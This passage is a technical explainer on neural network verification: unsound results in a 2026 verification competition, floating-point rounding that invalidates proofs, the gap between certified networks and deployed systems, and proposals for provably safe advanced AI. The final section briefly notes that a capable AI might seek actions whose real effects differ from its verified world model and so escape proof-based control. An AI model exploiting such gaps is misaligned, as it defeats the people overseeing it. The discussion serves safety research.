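Agate's total is so high partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples. It got no credit for any of its sat answers. A tool loses as many points for an invalid counterexample as for a false unsat, but an invalid counterexample is much less dangerous to a user, who can run the network on the input and see that it isn't a counterexample.

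The totals can also miss false proofs that no other tool refutes. In four benchmarks of the main track (NN4Sys, VGG16, ViT and YOLO), no tool found a violating input for any of the 484 queries, so nobody could have caught a false unsat there. About a fifth of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 unsat answers come from these four benchmarks. The competition hasn't tested those answers, though this is no evidence that they are wrong.

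A tool can get credit for unsat answers without proving them. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and returns unsat if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", since a search can miss the true extreme. The competition nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 unsat answers and penalized it only twice. On ACAS Xu, it got credit for 115 of the 139 unsat queries.

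The organisers plan a more rigorous evaluation of soundness. One idea is to use a benchmark's known answers as the reference where it has them, so that a false unsat can be caught even if no other tool finds the violation. Developers can also look for bugs inside the verifier with ACT, which runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that every internal value lies within the limits the verifier calculated. If the verifier calculates limits of 0 and 1.5 for the first ReLU of the running example, the input (1, 1) exposes the error because the ReLU outputs 2.

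Rounding has caused false proofs too. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed a network that triggers numerical errors in mixed-integer programming solvers, on which several complete verifiers rely. The same year, Jia and Rinard misled verifiers that used a different numerical precision from the network. When Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity repeated Zombori's test in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly still failed it, while DeepPoly, DeepZ, GCP-CROWN and the 64-bit version of β-CROWN passed. Only verifiers that used an optimisation solver failed.

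### Counterexamples near the boundary

Until 2026, a numerical tolerance could let two opposite answers both count as correct. The organisers now allow no tolerance on inputs. In the running example with the requirement y ≤ 2, a tool could previously submit the counterexample (1.00005, 0), which is just outside the square and gives y = 2.0001, but this is now invalid. The organisers compute the output by running each submitted input through fixed versions of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on an ordinary processor.

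The scoring rules kept a tolerance of 0.0001 for outputs because a tool and ONNX Runtime can calculate slightly different outputs from the same input. Without it, a tool could lose 150 points for a mathematically valid counterexample. However, a sat answer that relies on the tolerance can't refute an unsat answer. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output isn't necessarily exact. Fixing the software versions makes the verdicts repeatable, but another version might give a different verdict on a borderline input.

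The rule also compares answers about two different functions. Most verifiers prove unsat for the mathematical network, but the organisers check a counterexample by running the network in ONNX Runtime. If rounding pushed an output from exactly 2 to 2.0000002, the counterexample would be valid and a correct proof about the mathematical network would count as wrong.

### Why the order of additions matters

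A computer stores a floating-point number as a limited number of binary digits together with an exponent that sets the scale. The gaps between neighbouring numbers therefore grow with their size. In the 64-bit format, the gap reaches 2 at 2^53, which is about 9 × 10^15, so the format has no number for 2^53 + 1. The computer rounds this sum down to 2^53, and the order of the steps then changes the result:

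- (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 2^53 − 2^53 = 0
- (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, both results would be 1. The 32-bit format has the same problem at 2^24, or 16,777,216, where (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 gives 0 instead of the 1 that 64-bit arithmetic gives.

Networks rarely contain numbers this large, but each unit may add up thousands of products, and small differences can arise in every sum. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the batch size, which is the number of inputs the computer processes together. When many processor cores share the work, the order can even change from one run to the next. According to Szász and colleagues, another group has shown that reordering the operations can change a network's classification of an input.

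### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues use two terms for the two functions that a proof can be about. A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the mathematical network, and practically sound if they hold for every output that the network can produce in the environment where it runs. The environment includes the hardware, the software, the number format and the order of operations. Let f(x) be the exact lead of the correct label over a rival, and r(x) the set of all leads that the environment might calculate. The two claims are:

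- Theoretical: f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the domain.
- Practical: z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x), for every x in the domain that the number format can represent.

A property can hold for the network in exact arithmetic but fail for the network that runs with rounding, or the reverse. Rounding can turn a small positive lead of one output score over another into a negative one, or a small negative lead into zero. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because it still proves the property only for the theoretical network.

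Interval arithmetic that rounds its limits outwards is theoretically sound. Szász and colleagues proved that it is also practically sound if the network always adds in one fixed order and the verifier uses the same order, number format and rounding. If the environment allows any order, they proved that the interval can miss a possible output. The numbers 2^53, 1 and −2^53 show how:

- A verifier that starts with 2^53 − 2^53 never has to round, so its interval runs from 1 to 1. It misses the output 0, which a computer that adds in the other order would produce.
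- A verifier that starts with 2^53 + 1 has to round outwards and gets an interval from 2^53 to 2^53 + 2. After subtracting 2^53, the interval runs from 0 to 2 and contains both possible outputs.

The verifier would therefore have to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest or by absolute value can miss the lowest possible output. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, because a closely related problem is. More advanced methods such as CROWN don't avoid the difficulty, because they reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it when the inputs are fixed numbers.

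### Which verifiers failed

To test this in practice, Szász and colleagues modified a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the environment. In some environments it classified 98.11% of test images correctly, and in others only 0.11%. They then gave the modified networks to eight verifiers, using the first 100 images of the MNIST test set. A verifier passed only if it proved robustness for none of them. The networks differed in the feature of the environment that changed their behaviour:

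| Feature | Environments with the bad behaviour | Verifiers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 1 of 2 | All eight |
| Order of operations, easy version | 5 of 8 | None |
| Order of operations, harder version | 1 of 8 | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order of operations, hardest version | 0 of 8 | All eight |

The other four verifiers, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono, succeeded on the harder version. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, saying that the verifiers happened to use wider intervals or a different order of operations.

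The hardest version is weaker evidence than the others, because none of the eight environments produced the bad behaviour. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should detect it anyway, since nobody can list every order of operations that a complex system might use. Failures caused by number format are easier to avoid, because a developer usually knows whether a network will run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. The tests predate the 2026 competition, although α,β-CROWN still builds on β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN.

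These networks were designed to fail, so the results don't show how common the problem is in ordinary networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) investigates both cases. Its experiments use a robustness certifier that calculates in exact fractions and has been formally proved correct, so its results about the mathematical network are unlikely to be wrong.

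Murray found false guarantees on three ordinary image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, but only for input changes between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6 in size. An attack on every certified test image found no false guarantees at the distances people normally test, from 0.141 to 0.3.

Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors became about a million times larger. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the normal distance. The attack refuted 24 of those certificates by finding a nearby image that the network classified differently. It also refuted 204 certificates (2.5% of those issued) for a classifier of clothing pictures and 370 (7.9%) for a classifier of small colour photographs. Rounding therefore poses little risk to a developer who trained the network and sees comfortable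 margins, but someone who received the weights from a stranger can't rely on a proof in exact arithmetic.

### Including rounding in the bounds

One remedy is to always run the network with the same order of operations, number format and rounding. A verifier that follows the same steps then gives an answer that is sound in practice. But the developer has to know every detail of the calculation, and a new graphics processor, library version or batch size can invalidate the proof.

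A more flexible remedy is to calculate how large the rounding error can be in any order. When a computer adds n products, the total error is at most

((1 + u)^n − 1) × (sum of the absolute values of the products)

where u is the largest relative error of a single operation, 2^−24 in 32-bit arithmetic and 2^−53 in 64-bit arithmetic. For 2^53, 1 and −2^53, the absolute values add up to about 2^54 and the bound is about 6. The computed result must therefore lie between −5 and 7, whatever the order. This range includes both 0 and 1, but it is much wider than necessary.

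Murray combined this bound with Lipschitz-based certification, which uses a limit on how fast a network's scores can change. In the earlier three-class example, the input (0.6, 0.3) gives the scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5. Moving the input by a straight-line distance of ε changes x1 + x2 by at most √2·ε, so label 0's lead of 0.4 over label 2 can shrink by at most that much, which is 0.354 for ε = 0.25. Its lead of 0.6 over label 1 can shrink by at most 2ε, or 0.5. Label 0 therefore stays ahead of both, and the input is certified.

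This argument fails for the network that actually runs, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the limit for the mathematical network and subtracts two error terms:

computed lead − (largest loss from moving the input) − (rounding error at the input) − (rounding error at any nearby input) > 0

In the example, the two rounding terms add up to about 0.000001 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the remaining lead over label 2 is 0.046, so the certificate still holds. The new check rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments. On the three altered networks, it certified nothing at the normal distances.

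The extra terms also make the check reject some inputs that are in fact robust. Murray measured the cost on six networks. In the last column, the developer also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment, to measure how much rounding error really occurs:

| Data | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, including rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
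| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST (characters, 62 classes) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST (characters, 47 classes) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its images are large relative to the permitted change. The rounding terms grow with the size of the whole input, while the permitted loss grows only with the size of the change. As a vector, a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as the permitted change, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses only about one percentage point. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing for any network.

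The check takes a few milliseconds per input. A verifier can also account for its own rounding errors without using exact fractions throughout. Calculating the limits on how fast the scores can change took tens of hours for CIFAR-10 in exact arithmetic, but Murray did it in under 20 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic and adding the largest possible error to the result.

Other methods can lose far more certificates. Murray compared the check with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that also accounts for rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, GPUPoly lost most of its certificates on most of the networks because its error terms were large.

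The new check covers only networks in which every unit of a layer connects to every unit of the next, and it excludes smooth activations such as the sigmoid, whose calculation involves further rounding. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, with help from Claude Code and ChatGPT, but the Python program that issues the certificates has no correctness proof.

### Whole numbers and verified code

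Developers can also avoid floating-point numbers by using fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every value as a whole number of small units, such as hundredths. Sums are exact unless they grow too large for the format, so the order of addition doesn't matter. Rounding happens only when the computer multiplies or converts a value, and each rounding error has a fixed limit.

Suppose the compressed version of the running example, y′ = ReLU(0.9·x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), runs with all values in hundredths. If x1 is 0.55, the product 0.9·x1 is 0.495, which the computer has to round to 0.49 or 0.50. The rounding error is at most 0.005, and neither the additions nor the ReLU can increase it. A proof that the mathematical output stays below 2.49 therefore guarantees that the computed output stays below 2.5.

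Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to achieve practical soundness. But a network with coarsely rounded weights may be less accurate, and errors from each layer can accumulate in a deep network. A verifier can add error terms or model every rounding step exactly. Exact modelling is more precise, but each rounding step becomes a jump, which is harder to handle than a ReLU. Verifying quantised networks against requirements about individual bits is PSPACE-hard.

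The most direct remedy is to verify the code that runs, including its number formats and the order of its operations. As with proving a verifier correct, this requires exact descriptions of the libraries and the processor, and new proofs when they change. A less demanding approach is to prove once that the code's output never differs from the mathematical network's by more than a certain amount. Any verifier could then prove the requirement with that much margin.

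Small software details can invalidate even this. Murray's theory assumes that the computer rounds each operation in the standard way, but TensorFlow, a widely used library, replaces extremely small 32-bit numbers with zero. Murray therefore ran the networks with separate code and tested whether it rounded as the theory assumes. The tests support this assumption but don't prove it.

### What a checked certificate removes

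A checked certificate protects against wrong answers about the mathematical network if the checker is reliable and no error occurred before the proof began, for example when the verifier read the ONNX file.

The certificate doesn't cover differences between the mathematical network and the one that runs. For Murray's altered networks, the certifier used exact arithmetic and had a formal proof of correctness, but it still gave guarantees that were false for the networks that ran. A better checker would have accepted the same results, because they were true of the mathematical network.

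A certificate can cover rounding if the query includes it. For the running example, this means adding an error term to each sum:

- z1 = x1 + x2 + e1
- z2 = x1 − x2 + e2
- y = h1 + h2 + e3

In 32-bit arithmetic, the sums that feed the two ReLUs are at most 2 in size, so e1 and e2 are each at most about 1.2 × 10^−7. The final sum is at most 4, so e3 is at most about 2.4 × 10^−7. If both ReLUs are active, adding the equations gives:

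y = 2·x1 + e1 + e2 + e3 < 2.000001

The other leaves of the search tree change just as little, so the proof that y < 2.5 still works with nearly the same certificate. The checker needs no new rules, because the error terms are ordinary variables with upper and lower limits. Marabou's certificates have no error terms and treat every sum as exact. With error terms, the proof would apply to any computer that rounds 32-bit operations in the standard way, but the user would still have to trust that the computer does so.

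## What does a correct certificate leave unproved?

Even if a certificate is correct and the computer runs exactly the verified function, the certificate proves only that every input meeting the precondition gives an output meeting the postcondition. Whether this keeps anyone safe depends on which inputs arrive and what the rest of the system does with the outputs.

### Inputs outside the domain

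Suppose the running example controls a valve and its output has to stay below 2.5. If x1 reaches 1.3 while x2 is 0, the output is 2.6, and the proof for the square doesn't rule this out.

A reading can also be wrong while still inside the domain. If the true value of x1 is 1.3 but a faulty sensor reports 0.5, the network outputs 1. This meets the postcondition, although the valve may need to open much further. The precondition concerns the numbers that reach the network, and no proof about the network can show that those numbers match the true values.

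For many networks, nobody can write down the right domain. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that the inputs a network will receive in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition. The common substitute is small regions around the training examples, but a photograph taken in fog or with a new camera may lie outside all of them.

### Postconditions that are too weak

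A network that gives every input the label 0 is perfectly robust. In the three-class example, replacing the scores with the constants y0 = 1, y1 = 0 and y2 = 0 makes every local robustness query unsat, whatever the input and ε. The network's certified accuracy would be 33% if the three labels were equally common, because certified accuracy counts only images that it labels correctly.

A robustness certificate for a single image doesn't prove that the network's label is correct. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, an unsat answer from the verifier proves that it makes the same mistake on every image within distance ε. A larger ε doesn't always make the certificate more useful, because once ε is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, a network that still answers 3 is wrong.

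In the 2026 competition's YOLO benchmark, a network finds objects in a picture and draws a frame around each. According to Ladner and colleagues, the property holds if at least one frame still identifies the original object with enough confidence after the picture changes. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 queries. The proofs don't rule out extra frames around objects that don't exist, so a car using the network could still brake for an imaginary pedestrian.

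### Certified accuracy and the next image

One of the CIFAR-10 networks described earlier had a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 test images. This figure represents 6,604 separate proofs, one for each certified image. None of them covers a new photograph unless every pixel is within two brightness levels of the corresponding pixel in a single certified image.

Certified accuracy on the test images is only an estimate of certified accuracy on new photographs. If the new photographs come from the same source as the test images, the 95% confidence interval is about 65.1% to 67.0%. A different source can make a much larger difference. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* cites a study that found a 6% difference in accuracy when the whole image recognition process was considered, including camera noise and image processing.

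A user could also run the verifier on each new photograph. An unsat answer would prove that small changes to the photograph don't alter the network's label, but not that the label is right, because no person has labelled the photograph yet.

### Boxes around sentences

A domain can differ from what it is supposed to represent, and this is clearest with text. The SafeNLP benchmark grew out of work by Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), whose paper *NLP Verification* studied two classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human; recent EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't when asked. The other recognises medical questions. The basic versions labelled about 94% of test sentences correctly.

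Each SafeNLP domain is the smallest box that contains the 30-number embeddings of a sentence and its variants. A program generates the variants by changing letters or words, or by rephrasing the sentence with a language model.

Most points in such a box don't correspond to any sentence. For example, a box around a sentence and six variants has over a billion corners, but only seven points in it are known to correspond to sentences.

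The box can also contain a sentence that means something different from the original. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" It produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask whether the chatbot is human. If the box includes this sentence, a correct proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly label it as asking that question.

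Finally, real paraphrases can fall outside the box. To measure this, Casadio and colleagues generated 144,500 variants of the questions about being human and 11,209 of the medical ones, then counted how many fell inside different kinds of box:

| Questions | Boxes | Boxes verified | Variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| About being human | Within 0.005 of each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| About being human | Within 0.05 of each sentence | 0.00% | 38.47% |
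| About being human | Around word-level variants | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical | Within 0.005 of each sentence | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical | Within 0.05 of each sentence | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical | Around rephrased sentences | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest boxes are easy to verify but nearly useless, since for the medical questions they contain only 10 of the 11,209 variants. Boxes built from variants work better, but they still miss more than half of the variants in one dataset and 71% in the other. These figures understate how many variants lack a proof, because the last column also counts boxes that the verifier couldn't prove. A program generated the variants, so real users' wording may fall outside the boxes more often.

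The verification rates in the table come from ERAN, an incomplete verifier. With Marabou, the rate rose from 1.80% to 11.69% for the word-level boxes and from 50.09% to 61.57% for the rephrased ones. Training the classifiers to resist attacks inside the boxes raised the rates further, and the benchmark uses classifiers trained this way.

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found violating inputs for 662 of the 1,080 SafeNLP properties. A violating input doesn't prove that the classifier misreads any sentence, because the input is an embedding, which can't be converted back into a sentence and may not correspond to one. The 662 violations are therefore weak evidence of how often the classifier misreads real questions. To learn more, researchers would have to look for sentences with embeddings near the violating inputs and test them.

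The other 418 properties are proved. Any sentence whose embedding lies in one of their boxes gets the intended label, even if nobody has written it yet. Checking whether a given sentence lies in a box takes only 60 comparisons, but nobody can list every paraphrase in advance.

### From a network to a system

The classifier only produces a label, and the chatbot still has to give the right reply. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* sets out how a proof about a network could become a proof about a whole program. For the chatbot, it would need three claims:

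- The network gives the right label to every point in the boxes.
- Every way of asking the question has an embedding in one of the boxes.
- Whenever the network gives that label, the chatbot says that it is an AI.

A network verifier can prove only the claim about points in the boxes. The missing paraphrases show that the claim about embeddings is false for SafeNLP. The claim about the reply concerns the rest of the chatbot's software and needs a separate proof.

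A controller makes one decision after another, and proving a property of each decision does not by itself prove that the sequence is safe. Suppose a verifier proves that a car's network always brakes fully when the gap to a stationary obstacle is under 20 metres. At 30 metres a second, with a maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 metres to stop, so it can obey the proved rule at every moment and still crash.

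Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, found a similar failure in a network for avoiding aircraft collisions. The network first advised the pilot to climb, then to descend. Six seconds later the two aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which is defined as a near collision.

### Closed-loop verification

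Closed-loop verification follows the network and the physical system together over time:

1. Start with the set of all possible starting states, such as positions and speeds.
2. Bound the network's outputs over this set.
3. Use a model of the physics to bound the states that can follow.
4. Check whether any of these states is unsafe, then repeat with the new set.

Each set usually includes some states that can't occur, and these make the next set larger. After enough steps, the set may be too large to prove anything, so the problems attempted are small. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition that tested four tools on 12 benchmarks. No network had more than a thousand neurons, and the simulations covered 0.4 to 40 seconds. No tool solved the 40-second benchmark, a spacecraft docking manoeuvre.

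One benchmark, VerticalCAS, uses nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft is descending towards another aircraft 129 to 133 feet below, and the vertical separation must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. After most advice, the pilot may choose from three accelerations, so a verification tool also needs a model of the pilot. CORA and CROWN-Reach each tested two models, one in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration and one in which the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together.

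| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

When the aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second, the result depends entirely on how hard the pilot pulls up. Suppose the other aircraft is 129 feet below and the network immediately advises against descending. If the pilot responds with the middle acceleration, about 9.4 feet per second squared, the separation never falls below 102 feet. With the weakest, about 8 feet per second squared, the separation is down to 98 feet after three seconds.

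At 25.5 and 28.5 feet a second, the separation can fall below 100 feet within two seconds even if the pilot responds at once with the strongest acceleration in the model. No network could meet the requirement from those starting states, so the violations don't show that the advice was bad.

The proofs also cover less than they seem to. The aircraft start 25 seconds apart horizontally, so the ten-second test ends 15 seconds before they meet. The original requirement covers every combination of pilot choices, up to 3^10 = 59,049 of them, but the proofs check only the one in which the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest. That combination may not be the most dangerous, because a different choice can change the network's later advice.

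A certificate can also depend on assumptions about timing. In the single pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that it meets the requirement. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as responding continuously, and under that assumption the same controller does not meet it.

### Guarantees without a time limit

A proof that covers only ten seconds of driving is of limited use for a journey that may last hours. One way to remove the time limit is to find a set of safe states from which every possible step leads to a state in the same set. This property is called forward invariance, and proving it requires checking only one step from each state in the set. A system that starts in such a set stays safe indefinitely.

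The running example can show how this works. Let x1 be the water level in a tank, where −1 is the lowest safe level and 1 the highest, and let x2 be another sensor reading between −1 and 1. At each step, the network drains y/2 and an amount w flows in:

new level = x1 − y/2 + w

For every point in the square, x1 − y/2 lies between −1 and 0, so if the inflow w is always between 0 and 1, the new level is between −1 and 1. The query for a new level outside this range is unsat, so the tank never overflows or runs too low. But if the inflow can reach 1.2, the guarantee fails. From (1, 0), the network drains 1 and the new level is 1.2.

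The Cersyve benchmark contains queries of this kind for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each query covers the whole bounded state space, and the same file contains both the network and the physics. In 2026, three tools settled all 12 queries, proving six and finding violations in the other six.

Teuber and colleagues obtain guarantees without a time limit in a different way. Their method, VerSAILLE, reuses existing proofs from control theory. For a car that follows another car, it works as follows:

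1. Engineers write a rule that says which accelerations are safe at each distance and speed. The rule always permits full braking.
2. They use KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for physical systems, to prove that any controller that follows the rule avoids a collision.
3. A program turns the rule into a formula that the network's output must satisfy.
4. A verifier searches for a state covered by the proof in which the network breaks the formula. If none exists, the network has the same guarantee as the rule.

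The formula usually isn't linear, since braking distance depends on the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate its curves with straight lines, use an ordinary verifier, and check any apparent violation against the exact formula.

They applied the method to eight aircraft networks of 270 ReLUs each, one for each possible previous advisory except "clear of conflict". They proved that the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six were unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of violating inputs. Analysing each network took less than six hours.

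Such proofs cover large regions of inputs, whereas robustness is often criticized for covering only tiny regions around known examples. Here the proof covers relative heights of up to 8,000 feet and every time from 6 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. Verification also exposed a danger that tests had missed in a network that steered an airship. The network performed very well on average, but it was unsafe in large parts of the state space because unlikely gusts of wind could make it fail.

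The aircraft proofs assume that the other aircraft flies level, and they exclude any "clear of conflict" advice. When Teuber and colleagues allowed the other aircraft to climb or descend, a less thorough search found violations in the two "safe" networks as well.

Every closed-loop proof also depends on its model of the physical system. For example, the LSNC-ReLU benchmark for drone control replaces the drone's equations of motion with a second neural network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore applies only to a drone that moves exactly as this second network predicts. To extend it to a real drone, someone would have to bound the prediction error and account for it in the proof.

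### Keeping a guarantee in force

The simplest safeguard in use is a monitor that checks whether each input meets the precondition. If the precondition is a box, the check takes two comparisons per input variable, or ten for an ACAS Xu network, which has five variables. When an input falls outside the box, the system can ignore the network's output and switch to a simpler controller or alert a person.

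A monitor can also check the model of the physical system. In the tank example, it can calculate the inflow from two successive levels and the amount drained. An inflow of 1.2 shows that the model is wrong, but by then the tank may have overflowed. The monitor therefore needs a safety margin, such as a warning when the inflow reaches 0.9. It can't detect a sensor reading that is false but plausible, because detecting one usually requires a second sensor.

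If a network is too large to verify, the formula from VerSAILLE can serve as a monitor that checks each action the network proposes and blocks unsafe ones. The monitor protects the system without a proof about the network, but the system needs a safe alternative for each blocked action.

Monitors work less well for images because a new photograph almost never lies in an already verified box, and verifying a new box can take minutes.

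A certificate also applies only to the exact weights in the query. If one weight in the running example changes from 1 to 1.6, so that the first ReLU computes ReLU(1.6·x1 + x2), the output at (1, 0) becomes 2.6 and the old proof no longer applies. Retraining on the same data doesn't restore the old network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* cites a 2.9% difference in accuracy when the same training run was repeated on different platforms.

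Developers can sometimes avoid repeating the whole proof after changing a network. The compressed version of the running example stays within 0.1 of the original, so its output is at most 2.1, still below 2.5. For SafeNLP, changing the language model that produces the embeddings matters as much as changing the classifier, because the same sentence may then fall outside its box.

### Proofs in aviation

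Aviation regulators expect evidence about the whole system and how its developers built it. Manufacturers can organise this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published the report *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. Learning assurance is EASA's term for the evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in a system that learns from data.

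Collins Aerospace also contributed a benchmark to the competition. Its three networks use sensor readings to estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, which helps airlines plan maintenance. The robustness properties allow between 2 and 16 inputs to change by 5% to 40%. Other properties require the estimate to be monotonic near a given point or to stay within an expected range. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 queries, with 45 proofs and 17 violations.

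Proofs like these could support part of a safety case for such a network, alongside other evidence:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Small sensor errors don't change the estimate much | Unsat answers to robustness queries |
| More wear doesn't increase the estimated life | Unsat answers to monotonicity queries |
| Sensor readings stay within the verified ranges | Monitoring in flight |
| The estimates match how long components really last | Inspection and maintenance records |
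| A wrong estimate doesn't endanger the aircraft | Analysis of the whole maintenance process |

The violations also show where developers need to retrain the network or restrict its use. But the robustness and monotonicity properties apply only near points chosen at random from a test dataset, so developers still have to argue in the safety case that those points represent real flights.

### Proofs as a basis for safe advanced AI

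Some researchers want to use proofs to control AI systems far more capable than these networks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a general framework that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm and need not rule harm out entirely.

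Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that proofs are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their main reason is that even a superintelligent system can't do what is mathematically impossible. Tests don't offer the same protection, since a system more capable than its testers may find failures they never thought of.

Critics, including Andrew Dickson in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), reply that the proof would apply only to a model of the world. Predicting whether a molecule will harm people, for example, would require a far more accurate model of the human body than anyone has, along with detailed data about the people exposed to the molecule.

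Evidence from smaller systems supports this objection. VerticalCAS has three inputs and one pilot, and a small change in how hard the pilot climbs makes the system violate the property that was proved. A model of how an AI could affect a society would have to include the behaviour of millions of people. A capable AI might also look for actions whose real effects differ from those in the model, so modelling errors that rarely matter in an aircraft could matter much more.

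Harm is also hard to specify. SafeNLP's boxes are meant to capture only one question, whether a chatbot is human, and they still miss many ways of asking it. The rule "Don't help anyone cause serious harm" covers far more situations, and people disagree about many of them.

Supporters can prove narrower rules instead. "This chip runs only programs signed with one of these keys" is a precise statement about hardware and software, and proving it doesn't require a model of society. Such a rule could limit who runs a dangerous system. But somebody still has to decide which programs to sign, and the proof doesn't show that those programs are harmless.

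Another response is to verify programs instead of networks. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes that developers shouldn't deploy their most powerful networks. They would use the networks to discover algorithms, then have an AI write each algorithm as an ordinary program with a proof that it meets a human-written specification. Users would have to trust only the specification and a proof checker, which Tegmark says can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

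Tegmark calls this "vericoding" and reports that AI systems wrote both the program and the proof successfully 82% of the time in Dafny (a programming language designed for verification), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean (a proof assistant). When the AI had to write only the proof for an existing program, the success rate was 96%, up from 68% a year earlier. These figures are probably out of date, given the AI-written software proofs that Anthropic reported in October 2026.

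The proposal avoids the main difficulties of verifying large networks, because an ordinary program can be structured to be easier to prove correct. However, the success rates measure only how often the AI met the specification it was given, not whether the specification was right. Tegmark also only conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn more of their knowledge into programs.

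How much this would help depends on the task. Tegmark's example is an algorithm for flying a rocket to a space station. Engineers can specify much of that task. The docking benchmark, for instance, sets a speed limit that depends on the spacecraft's distance from the target and is about 0.4 metres a second at 100 metres. Nobody has a comparable formula for recognising a pedestrian, so a program extracted from a vision network would lack a complete specification, just as the network does.
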